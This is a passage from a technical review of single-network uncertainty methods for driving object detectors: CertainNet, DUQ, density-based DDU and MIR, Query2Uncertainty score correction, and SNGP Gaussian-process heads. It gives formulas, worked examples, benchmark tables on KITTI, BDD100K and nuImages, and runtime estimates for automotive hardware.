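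DUQ compares one vector per class for each image, while CertainNet compares one per class at every position on the heatmap. CertainNet applies the same matrix $W_c$ at every position with a 1×1 convolution, a standard layer that accelerators run efficiently, but the output is large. For a 1280 × 384 image, the heatmap has 320 × 96 positions, and storing 512 numbers for each of three classes at every position takes 94 MB at two bytes per number. Writing this data to memory and reading it back takes almost 1 ms at the peak bandwidth of NVIDIA's Orin, unless the compiler can keep it on the chip.

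Plain DUQ did not train properly on this task, so Gasperini and colleagues made several changes:

- **Balanced center updates.** In DUQ, the number of examples in a batch affects how far a center moves. Street scenes have many cars and few cyclists, so the steps would vary widely. CertainNet first averages the examples in the batch and then moves the center by a fixed share. It gives most weight to the middle of each object. A position where the training heatmap is 0.9 counts 0.12 times as much as the middle itself, because CertainNet raises the heatmap value to the 20th power.
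- **A new regularizer.** CertainNet drops the gradient penalty and instead penalizes the squared distance between each object's vector and the center of its class. This keeps the center in the middle of the training examples. In the plain version it often sat at their edge.
- **Steadier training.** The centers move quickly at first and slowly later, the length scale shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, and examples more than three length scales from their center do not affect it. During the last ten epochs, most of the training settings stay as they were and only the objectness head keeps learning.

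On cars in KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Germany, these changes raised average precision from 76.4 to 89.4, and the new regularizer alone raised it to 87.3. Average precision summarizes how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. A measure of how well the uncertainty identified correct boxes fell slightly, from 81.6 to 78.2, so the changes mainly improved detection.

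The new regularizer also applies only to labeled objects. It does not push unfamiliar inputs away from the centers, so CertainNet has no explicit protection against feature collapse.

### Four uncertainties for each box

CertainNet reports a separate uncertainty for an object's existence, class, location and size:

- Objectness uncertainty is one minus the highest class score at the peak.
- Class uncertainty compares that score with those of the other classes. If pedestrian and cyclist both score 0.32, it is high. If pedestrian scores 0.32 and everything else is near zero, it is low. Plain DUQ would report an uncertainty of 0.68 in both cases.
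- Location uncertainty is the spread of the heatmap around the peak, divided by the width or height of the box. A sharp peak means a certain location.
- Size uncertainty measures how much the boxes predicted at neighboring positions disagree. If the predicted width is 100 pixels and two equally weighted neighbors give 95 and 105, the uncertainty is 5/100, or 0.05.

The location and size estimates need no extra training and would also work on an ordinary CenterNet. They resemble a small ensemble drawn from one image, but its members share all their weights and most of their pixels. If the network predicts the wrong width for an unusual vehicle, the neighboring predictions may well have the same error.

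Objectness has a more serious limitation because of its formula. A patch of empty road scores close to zero because it lies far from every center, but a deer may also lie far from every center and score close to zero. The threshold that removes the road would then remove the deer, so an object that DUQ would flag in a classifier may get no box.

### CertainNet on unfamiliar roads

Gasperini and colleagues trained every detector on KITTI's 3,712 training images and tested it on two other datasets without further training. BDD100K contains dashcam images from American cities, including snow, fog and night scenes. nuImages comes from Boston and Singapore. Apart from the speeds, the results in the table are for cars. The errors are percentages, so an ECE of 4.9 is 0.049 on a scale from zero to one.

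| | CertainNet | CenterNet | Five-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 16.5 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Average precision, BDD100K | 40.9 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| Average precision, nuImages | 53.1 | 43.9 | 35.3 |
| ECE, KITTI | 4.6 | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| ECE, BDD100K | 4.9 | 7.8 | 25.6 |
| ECE, nuImages | 7.8 | 5.5 | 17.7 |
| Location calibration error, BDD100K | 14.8 | 25.7 | 3.3 |
| Location calibration error, nuImages | 16.2 | 27.1 | 3.4 |
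| Cars reported, BDD100K | 26,802 | 20,210 | 16,440 |
| Cars reported, nuImages | 4,905 | 3,714 | 3,229 |

On a Quadro RTX 4000, a desktop GPU, CertainNet took 61 ms per frame and CenterNet 49 ms, a factor of 1.23. If that factor held on a car's computer, the illustrative detector would take 14.7 ms and fit both budgets. At its measured 16.5 frames per second, CertainNet would not keep up with a camera recording 30 frames per second, although the paper calls it real-time.

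CertainNet's strongest results are in detection, where it was clearly better than the other detectors at finding cars on unfamiliar roads. It also had the lowest ECE on BDD100K, but plain CenterNet's was lower on nuImages. The comparison used raw confidence scores for CenterNet and the ensemble. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation and might have narrowed the ECE gap on KITTI and BDD100K. CertainNet, CenterNet and the ensemble were practically equal at separating correct boxes from incorrect ones on BDD100K, with AUROCs between 91.2 and 92.0.

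For location, CertainNet did better than a version of CenterNet to which Gasperini and colleagues had added the same location estimate, but CertainNet's error was still more than four times the ensemble's on both unfamiliar datasets.

The ensemble's poor ECE is weak evidence about ensembles in general. Each of the five detectors returns its own set of boxes, and a clustering step decides which boxes show the same car. Gasperini and colleagues tuned this step on KITTI and blame it for the ensemble's weak detection on other data. Beemelmanns and colleagues had similar trouble with a six-member ensemble for 3D detection. Its clustering merged neighboring objects such as traffic cones, and mean average precision fell from 38.3 for the single detector to 33.2 for the ensemble.

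The comparison also depends on how many boxes each detector reported, and CertainNet reported 63% more cars on BDD100K than the ensemble. A detector that reports only the easy cars can have a small location error for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare the errors on cars that all the detectors found and count missed cars separately.

### Fitting a density to stored features

Distance from a single center ignores how the features of a class are spread. If the features of cars vary by about 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is unremarkable in the first direction but extreme in the second. A Gaussian density accounts for this because it has a covariance matrix (how much the features vary in each direction) as well as a mean.

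Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, leaves the softmax head in place and adds the density afterward:

1. Train a network with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) and spectral normalization.
2. Run the training images through the network once and store their features $z$.
3. For each class, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the stored features, and its share $\pi_c$ of the training set.
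4. For each new input, compute the density $q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar.

The softmax still measures ambiguity between known classes. Mukhoti and colleagues argue mathematically for keeping it separate from the density, because the mixture of Gaussians that best describes where features lie generally does not give the best class probabilities. The separation also lets an engineer apply temperature scaling to the softmax without changing the density.

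An experiment on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, showed the difference. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones but took arbitrary values on pictures of clothing. The density separated clothing from digits but not ambiguous digits from clear ones. The difference matters when a company chooses which images to label. With a pool of sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one, a model trained on the images DDU chose reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

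Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, DDU reached an AUROC of 97.9, about the same as a five-member ensemble (97.7). A harder test used ImageNet and a set of unfamiliar objects chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. DDU scored 59.4 there, ahead of a three-member ensemble at 55.5, but neither is far above the 50 of random guessing. On VGG-16, a network without residual connections, DDU fell to 51.7, so whether the method is worth trying depends on the backbone.

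Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, also fitted Gaussians to stored features, but tried a different protection against collapse. During training, a second network (a decoder) has to rebuild the input image $x$ from the features. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt image and MSE is the mean squared error over its pixels. Features that discard too much of the image make rebuilding it impossible. The car does not need the decoder, so this protection adds no computation at run time. Later work calls the method MIR. It does not require residual connections, but the mean squared error weights all pixels equally, so a distant pedestrian contributes very little to it.

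In their experiments without the decoder, more new images counted as unfamiliar when density was measured in early layers. Densities from later layers behaved more like ensembles, probably because the network had by then filtered out details irrelevant to the task. Adding the decoder improved OOD detection but made the estimates less reliable close to the training data. They warn against tuning such a method on OOD detection alone, since an unfamiliar image is a problem only if the network performs badly on it.

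Early layers also have too many features for a direct fit. A covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d^2$ entries, and fewer than $d$ examples of a class are not enough to determine them. MIR first reduces the number of features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. For segmentation, Postels and colleagues (2022) fitted one mixture to the features from all image positions and interpolated the resulting values to full resolution.

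### Why a low density need not mean an error

Density measures how common a feature vector is, but the chance of an error depends on how close the vector lies to the boundary between two classes. For example, suppose a single feature has values around 0 for pedestrians and around 2 for cyclists, both classes have a standard deviation of 1, and both are equally common.

| Feature value | Density | Chance that the better guess is wrong |
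|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.242 | 50% |
| −1.5 | 0.065 | 0.7% |

A value of 1 lies exactly between the classes, so both are equally likely, yet the density is high because many pedestrians and cyclists have values near 1. A value of −1.5 is unusual but almost certainly a pedestrian. Ranking by density would therefore flag the second object for checking and accept the first. Density is still useful for OOD detection, because a value of 10 would have a density near zero, while a softmax would predict "cyclist" with very high confidence.

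Real features add to the problem because they also encode lighting, color and background. A familiar kind of car at an unusual time of day can have a low density even when the network labels it correctly.

Postels and colleagues (2022) found this pattern on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The error-ranking AUROC was 0.67 for DDU and 0.79 for MIR, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary softmax and 0.85 for an ensemble. DUQ, which also uses its distances to make predictions, reached 0.77. On driving images, both DDU and MIR ranked errors worse than the plain network. An engineer who adopts a density method should therefore keep the softmax or sigmoid score for ranking boxes and use the density to detect unfamiliar scenes.

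### Correcting a detector's scores with density

The density can also be used to adjust the detector's own score, as *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns et al.) does for a camera-based and a LiDAR-based 3D detector. Its density models compare each of the detector's 900 candidate objects with correct detections from the training set. A candidate in heavy snow tends to have a lower density.

The simplest version of the method extends temperature scaling. Instead of one temperature $T$ for all inputs, each candidate gets its own:

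$$T(z) = T\,\bigl[1+\gamma\tanh\bigl(s\,d(z)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $d(z)$ is the candidate's log-density relative to the calibration data, in standard deviations. The fitted number $s$ sets how strongly the density affects the temperature, and $\gamma$ limits the correction. Suppose $T$ is 1.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. A box with a logit of 2 and typical density gets a confidence of 0.84. If a low density makes $s\,d(z)$ equal to 1, the temperature rises to 1.66 and the confidence falls to 0.77. This box's confidence cannot fall below 0.75, however unfamiliar the object is.

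A higher temperature moves every sigmoid score toward 0.5, so it raises the low ones. In the same example, the score of a box with a logit of −2 would rise from 0.16 to 0.23, although it should fall if unfamiliar boxes are more often false. A second version avoids this by adding the density to the detector's score with a fitted weight, so a low density can lower any score. It then uses isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the adjusted scores to the observed precision.

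Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted all corrections on ordinary images from nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. They then tested the corrections on ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. In a separate test, they trained and calibrated the camera detector on Boston scenes and ran it on scenes from Singapore. The table gives the camera detector's calibration error for class scores, in percent, with a separate correction for each class.

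| Correction | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 | 13.04 | 10.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.31 | 10.27 | 8.51 |
| Temperature scaling with density | 5.77 | 9.66 | 7.99 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.00 | 7.45 | 5.14 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 2.96 | 7.21 | 3.65 |

Density helped most in the move to Singapore, where it cut the error of isotonic regression by 29%. On corrupted images it reduced the error by only 3%, leaving it more than twice as high as on ordinary images. Fitting a separate correction for each class, which any team can do first without a density model, reduced the error on corrupted images much more. Separate isotonic corrections left an error of 7.45 on these images, compared with 11.97 for a single correction across all classes.

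The method also corrects the predicted variances of a box's position, size and orientation. The gains were again modest. In Singapore, the calibration error for position fell from 8.58 with ordinary scaling to 8.44 with density. But with one correction for all classes, density made the camera detector's size estimates worse on corrupted images (6.91 against 6.05).

The choice of density model determines whether the method is fast enough for a car. Normalizing flows, networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one, gave the best results but took 8.99 ms for 300 candidates on an A100, a data-center GPU. Gaussians took 0.58 ms. With 4.7 ms left for estimating uncertainty, the flows would be too slow even on the A100, and both would probably take longer on a car's chip.

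Gaussians need less compute than flows but gave only part of the benefit. With Gaussians, the camera detector's class calibration error on corrupted images was 7.43, almost the same as the 7.45 without any density model. For position, they achieved about 70% of the flows' improvement. When compute is limited, Gaussians are therefore worth adding for the box positions, but separate isotonic corrections already provide nearly all of the gain for the class scores.

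## Spectral-normalized Gaussian process heads

DDU measures unfamiliarity with a separate density, without changing the class scores. A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) builds the measurement into the output layer, so the class scores become less confident as features move away from the training data. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), Liu, Lin and colleagues started with an ordinary classifier, limited how far each backbone layer can stretch its input, and replaced the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The network still trains on the usual classification loss.

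Their justification is a worst-case argument. Suppose the network knows nothing about the right answer for unfamiliar inputs. Any confident guess could then be completely wrong, so the guess with the smallest worst-case loss gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability. The best prediction overall is a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\,\frac{1}{K}$$

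If the network assigns "car" a probability of 0.94 among three classes and the input has a 50% chance of being familiar, the mixture lowers that probability to 0.64. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the worst case can be too pessimistic. For example, a pickup may be unfamiliar to a network trained on other trucks, but "truck" is still a sensible guess.

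### What a Gaussian process does

A Gaussian process predicts a value from the training examples near it. Before it has any data, it assumes an average value of zero everywhere, with a variance of 1. A kernel then sets how similar the values at two points should be. SNGP uses the radial basis function kernel, which depends only on the distance between two feature vectors $h$ and $h'$:

$$k(h,h') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

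The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 and there is a single training object, whose logit is known to be exactly 3. The predicted logit for a new object is then $3k$, and its variance is $1-k^2$:

| Distance from the training object | Similarity | Predicted logit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
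| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

An ordinary output layer multiplies the features by weights, so its confidence depends on how far the features are from the boundary between classes. An unfamiliar object far from that boundary can receive a very large logit.

An exact Gaussian process compares every training example with every other. For 100,000 examples, the similarity matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up 40 GB at 32-bit precision. Inverting it takes on the order of $10^{15}$ operations. SNGP therefore uses an approximation whose size does not depend on the number of training examples.

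### Limiting how far a layer can stretch its input

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix $W$ is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Spectral normalization keeps this norm at or below a chosen bound $c$. After each training step, it estimates the norm as $\hat\lambda$ and, if $\hat\lambda > c$, multiplies $W$ by $c/\hat\lambda$.

Power iteration provides the estimate without a full decomposition of the matrix. It repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector, which turns toward the direction of greatest stretch:

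$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\lVert W^\top u\rVert},\qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\lVert Wv\rVert},\qquad \hat\lambda = u^\top W v$$

For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and a starting vector $v$ that points equally in both, the successive estimates of the spectral norm are 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00. With a bound of 0.9, the layer's weights are then multiplied by 0.3. Liu and colleagues (2020) found one iteration per training step sufficient. Weights change little between steps, so each estimate can start from the previous vector.

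A common shortcut for convolutions is to flatten the filters into a matrix and measure its norm, but this can underestimate how much the convolution amplifies its input. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has a norm of 1 when flattened, but it multiplies the brightness of a uniform patch of road by 3. Running power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose avoids this error.

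The weights are fixed after training, so the engineer can store them in normalized form. Spectral normalization then adds nothing to the running time.

### Why the backbone needs residual connections

Spectral normalization sets only the upper limit of the two-sided condition. Residual connections supply the lower limit, which rules out feature collapse. A residual block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input and returns $x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes distances by a factor of at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs that the shortcut carries forward. For $B$ such blocks,

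$$(1-\alpha)^B\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, distances can shrink to 0.02% of their original size or grow 130-fold. With $\alpha = 0.9$, they can shrink by a factor of a trillion. At $\alpha = 1$ there is no guarantee, since $g(x) = -x$ would map every input to the same output.

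### Replacing the kernel with random cosines

SNGP passes the features through a fixed layer of $D$ random cosines:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(W_L h + b_L)$$

The entries of $W_L$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b_L$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. Neither changes during training. To use a length scale $\ell$ other than 1, one divides $h$ by $\ell$ first.

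The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference between their angles plus half the cosine of the sum of their angles. The random offsets in $b_L$ make the sum term average to zero. The difference term, averaged over the normal weights, is exactly $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$, the kernel with $\ell = 1$. So $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ approximates the kernel, and a linear layer on top of $\phi$ behaves approximately like a Gaussian process. The layer's output weights $\beta$ are the only learned parameters in the new head.

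The approximation is noisy. When two objects are far apart, their true similarity is zero, but an estimate made with $D$ cosines is typically off by $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.03 for 1,024 cosines. Halving that error requires four times as many cosines. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues (2022), the approximation showed the same overall behavior as an exact Gaussian process, plus some periodic ripples.

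### Measuring how firmly the data fix the weights

Training finds a single best set of output weights. The Laplace approximation then measures how sharply the loss rises when those weights move. A steep rise means the data fix the weights firmly in that direction, and a flat one means they could have many other values. The method treats the uncertainty as Gaussian and takes its inverse covariance, called the precision matrix, from this curvature. For a yes-or-no class,

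$$\Sigma^{-1} = sI + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training object $i$, $\phi_i$ is its vector of cosines, and the ridge $s$ is the precision before any data. The variance of a new object's logit is

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

Suppose the ridge is 0.05, and 110 training objects share a cosine vector of length 1 and each have a probability of 0.9. Together they add $110 \times 0.09 = 9.9$ to the precision in that direction. A new object with the same vector gets a variance of $1/9.95 = 0.10$. An object with a perpendicular vector gets $1/0.05 = 20$, the highest variance this ridge allows.

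The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ makes confidently classified objects contribute very little to the precision. An object with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.25, but one with 0.9999 contributes only 0.0001. If a network is that confident about 100,000 training objects, together they add only 10, or an average of about 0.01 in each of 1,024 directions. A ridge of 1 would be about 100 times larger, so familiar and unfamiliar objects would get nearly the same variance. This is a good reason to choose a small ridge, such as the 0.001 that Liu and colleagues (2020) used.

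### Building the precision matrix

The engineer can build the matrix in one pass through the training data:

1. Set the matrix to $sI$ at the start of the last epoch.
2. For each batch, add $p_i(1-p_i)\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ for every object.
3. Invert the matrix once and store the result.

Strictly, the features should stay frozen during this pass. Liu and colleagues (2022) kept training them and saw no significant difference, probably because features barely change so late in training. A separate pass after training is cleaner because the features are fixed, and the engineer can repeat it without retraining the network.

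The 2020 paper also describes a moving average, which multiplies the old matrix by $m$ at each batch and adds $1-m$ times the new batch's sum. This suits an endless stream of data, but the matrix settles at the size of one batch's sum, so variances come out much larger than with a full sum. Also, with $m = 0.999$, less than 1% of the starting ridge remains after 5,000 batches, and the inversion can become unstable. The paper's text gives $m$ as 0.999, but its table of settings gives 0.0999, which would give the last batch alone 90% of the weight and is presumably a misprint. The full sum does not require choosing $m$.

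### From a variance to a probability

The head now returns a Gaussian distribution for each logit, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The probability is the average of the sigmoid over that distribution. This average has no exact formula, but the mean-field approximation comes close:

$$p \approx \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v}}\right)$$

The sigmoid resembles the cumulative normal curve, whose average over a Gaussian has an exact formula, unlike the sigmoid's. The factor $\pi/8$, about 0.39, comes from matching the slopes of the two curves at zero.

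A logit of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 0.953. With a variance of 0.1, as for the familiar object above, the divisor is 1.02 and the probability is 0.95. With a variance of 20, the divisor is 2.98 and the probability falls to 0.73.

For several classes, the same divisor is applied to the logits inside the softmax. With logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a shared variance of 20, the car's probability falls from 0.94 to 0.62. The car remains the predicted class because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, so a shared variance, like temperature scaling, does not affect accuracy. Separate variances can change the prediction, since a logit of 3 with a variance of 20 becomes 1.01, which is lower than the 1.96 produced by a logit of 2 with a variance of 0.1.

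The alternative is to draw random logits from the Gaussian and average their softmax outputs. Only the last step repeats, so this takes far less compute than MC dropout on the whole network. Liu and colleagues (2020) drew ten samples, and in the 2022 paper, the mean-field formula performed about as well. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg treat this closed-form formula as the default for SNGP.

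### Newer ways to avoid sampling

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, trace the difficulty to the softmax. Averaging its numerator and denominator separately gives a simple formula that adds half of each logit's variance to that logit. But if all classes share one variance, the added term cancels and the probabilities do not change. An SNGP head with this formula would be as confident as an ordinary network about an unfamiliar object such as a deer.

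They replace the softmax with a function applied to each class separately, followed by division by the total. With the sigmoid, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c \approx \frac{\text{sigmoid}\left(m_c/\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v_c}\right)}{\sum_{j}\text{sigmoid}\left(m_j/\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v_j}\right)}$$

For logits of 4, −3 and −4, the leading class gets a probability of 0.94 if the logits have no variance and 0.63 if each has a variance of 20. Replacing the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve gives each term an exact average, without the factor $\pi/8$. The remaining error comes from averaging each term and the total separately, and vanishes if the total is constant. The part of the error bound due to the sigmoid approximation provably does not grow with the number of classes.

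The method can also return a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. An engineer can use it to calculate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty without sampling, which the single probability from the mean-field formula does not allow. Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) tested the approach with SNGP and two other methods on ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets, and report better uncertainty estimates than with softmax sampling.

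An existing softmax classifier needs retraining with the new output function. Many detectors, though, already train each class with its own sigmoid and can use the binary formula directly. Avoiding samples also helps these detectors less than it helps a classifier with a thousand classes, because they have only three to ten.

### What the variance costs

With 1,024 cosines, the covariance matrix has 1.05 million entries and takes up 4.2 MB at 32-bit precision. Computing each variance takes about one multiply-add per entry. The times in the table are for one matrix shared by all classes, counting a multiply-add as two operations. They are calculated at Orin's 32-bit peak of 5.2 trillion operations per second, so real times will be longer.

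| Output | Variances | Multiply-adds | Time at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 300 queries | 300 | 0.3 billion | 0.12 ms |
| Detector with 900 queries | 900 | 0.9 billion | 0.36 ms |
| Segmentation map, 128 × 256 | 32,768 | 34 billion | 13 ms |

A query here is one of the candidate slots in which some detectors look for objects. The cosines add about a quarter to the computation in each case if each feature vector has 256 numbers. A query-based detector can probably run the head even if only 4.7 ms is available, but running it on the segmentation map takes more than twice that long at peak speed. The map's cosine vectors also take up 134 MB.

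The 2020 version of SNGP keeps a separate matrix for each class, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ differs between classes. For a segmentation network with 19 classes, this requires 80 MB of matrices and 250 ms per frame. Sharing one matrix across classes reduces both, and one way to do so is to give every training object a weight of 1, as the regression version does. This also keeps confident objects from dropping out of the sum.

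Factoring the covariance as $\Sigma = LL^\top$, with $L$ triangular, saves about half the multiplications. The variance is then the squared length of $L^\top\phi$, which rounding errors cannot make negative.

### Cheaper covariances

Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix would cut the work to 1,024 multiply-adds per output, but it can make the variance estimate useless. Consider the earlier example, with a ridge of 0.05 and 110 identical objects, but with only two cosines, which equal each other for all of these objects. The full matrix gives a variance of 0.10 to a new object with the same two values, and 20 to one whose second value has the opposite sign. The diagonal gives both objects 0.2, because it uses only the squares of the values, which are the same for both. An object's familiarity depends on the combination of its cosines, and that information is in the off-diagonal entries.

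A low-rank version keeps much more of it. The data part of the precision matrix has directions $u_j$ with strengths $\lambda_j$, and the engineer keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$v(x) \approx \frac{1}{s}\left[\lVert\phi\rVert^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\lambda_j}{s+\lambda_j}\,(u_j^\top\phi)^2\right]$$

With $r = 64$, each output needs about 66,000 multiply-adds, a sixteenth of what the full matrix requires. The segmentation map then takes 2.1 billion multiply-adds, or 0.8 ms at peak throughput. Dropping the weaker directions can only raise the variance, so any error overstates the uncertainty. The formula should stay at 32-bit precision because it subtracts nearly equal numbers for familiar objects. Before adopting the approximation, the engineer can compare it with the full matrix on stored features.

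Another way to save time on a segmentation map is to compute the variance at every fourth position in each direction and interpolate the rest. This also cuts the work to a sixteenth, but small objects may fall between the computed positions.

*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) adds a low-rank matrix to an SNGP head to model how labeling errors correlate between classes, such as similar breeds of dog. This matrix is separate from the SNGP head's own covariance. A detector might benefit from it if annotators often confuse vans and trucks. Fortuin and colleagues also point out that SNGP covers only part of a model's uncertainty, since it treats the backbone's weights as certain.

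### Fitting the head to a detector

Both papers by Liu and colleagues and the one by Mucsányi and colleagues tested only classification, apart from a one-dimensional regression test in the 2022 paper, so their results don't show how the method behaves in a detector. One problem is that a high variance, like a higher temperature, raises low sigmoid scores, which can create false boxes on background. An unfamiliar patch of road with a logit of −3 has a score of 0.05, but a variance of 20 raises it to 0.27, which is enough to create a false box at a threshold of 0.2. It is safer to use the plain logits to decide which boxes to keep and attach the variance as a separate warning.

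Most candidates in a detector are background, so they can dominate the precision matrix. An unfamiliar animal whose features resemble roadside vegetation might then get a low variance. Building the matrix from labeled objects alone avoids this, but it makes ordinary background look unfamiliar. Testing both choices on held-out scenes would show which works better.

For box coordinates, the regression version needs no conversion to probabilities. Its variance depends only on where the features lie, so two equally familiar cars get the same variance even if one is half hidden. The detector still needs to predict a separate variance for ambiguity such as occlusion.

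### Settings and signs of trouble

The values in the table come from the CIFAR experiments of Liu and colleagues (2020), which used a Wide ResNet (a residual network with many channels per layer) as the backbone.

| Setting | Value | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound $c$ | 6 | Accuracy falls, because blocks can barely change their input | Variance stays low on unfamiliar images |
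| Number of cosines | 1,024 | Variance jumps between similar objects | Time grows with the square of the number |
| Kernel scale | 2.0 | Ordinary validation images look unfamiliar | Everything looks familiar |
| Ridge | 0.001 | The inversion becomes unstable | Variance hardly differs between images |

One recommended way to choose the norm bound is to try 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keep the smallest value that preserves the original network's accuracy. This search requires no unfamiliar images.

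The kernel scale has to fit the typical distances between features. If two cars are usually 4 apart, a length scale $\ell$ of 1 gives them a similarity of 0.0003, and every new car looks unfamiliar. A scale of 4 gives 0.61 and a scale of 40 gives 0.995. Liu and colleagues (2020) found their results insensitive to this setting, but they also normalized the features before the cosines, which keeps distances in a predictable range. (Their formula divides by $2\ell$ instead of $2\ell^2$, so their 2.0 corresponds to 1.4 here.)

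The 2022 version adds an amplitude that multiplies the kernel, scaling all variances equally. It acts much like a temperature, and Liu and colleagues (2022) fit it on a small held-out set of familiar images. It has little effect on OOD detection because it does not change the order of the variances.

The backbone may need a different training schedule too. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, SNGP worked better with a learning rate of 0.04 instead of 0.1 and 250 epochs instead of 200.

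### The original experiments

Both papers compared SNGP with versions that had only one of its two parts. The table gives the ECE for image classification on artificially corrupted images. The ensembles had ten members.

| | Plain network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process head only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2020 paper | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
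| CIFAR-10, 2022 paper | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-100, 2022 paper | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet, 2022 paper | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

SNGP was much better calibrated than a plain network in every case, and its accuracy on ordinary images was within 0.1 percentage points of the plain network's. But the ensemble was more accurate than SNGP on corrupted ImageNet images (44.9% against 41.1%). The fitted amplitude may explain part of the calibration gain in the 2022 results, so an engineer should compare SNGP with a plain network after temperature scaling.

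The results for OOD detection were closer. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the 2022 paper reports an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP on images of house numbers, compared with 0.946 for the plain network and 0.947 for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more like the training images, SNGP reached 0.902 and the ensemble 0.914.

These scores use the highest class probability as the measure of confidence. Another measure, from the logits $z_k$, did better on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.984:

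$$u = \frac{K}{K+\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

Unlike the softmax, this uncertainty measure uses the overall size of the logits. In a Gaussian process, the logits shrink toward zero far from the training data. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an uncertainty of 0.05, while three logits of zero give 0.5.

In the 2020 paper, SNGP took 6.25 ms per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.91 ms for the plain network and 38.1 ms for the ensemble. SNGP therefore took 60% longer than the plain network, although the paper describes its latency as that of a single network. Spectral normalization accounted for 1.3 ms, which a deployed network can avoid by storing the normalized weights. The head's running time depends on the number of outputs, so the 60% figure does not carry over to a large detector.

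### Whether the backbone preserves distance

The 2022 rows of the table cast some doubt on the theory behind SNGP. On both CIFAR datasets, the Gaussian process head alone did as well as the full method, and on ImageNet the difference was small. In the 2020 paper, the head alone did about as badly as spectral normalization alone. The two papers differ in how they turn variances into probabilities and in the fitted amplitude, and either difference might explain the change.

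The norm bound gives another reason for doubt. The theorem requires each block's correction to scale distances by a factor below 1, but the Wide ResNet needed a bound of 6 to stay accurate, so the theorem no longer applies. Liu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this and ask whether another mechanism could explain the results.

The theorem also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input. In a demonstration with two interlocking half-moons, SNGP's uncertainty closely matched that of an exact Gaussian process, while an ensemble gave confident predictions far from the data. The network in that demonstration expanded two input numbers into 128. A camera network instead reduces about six million numbers per frame to a few hundred per object and has to discard most of the differences between images.

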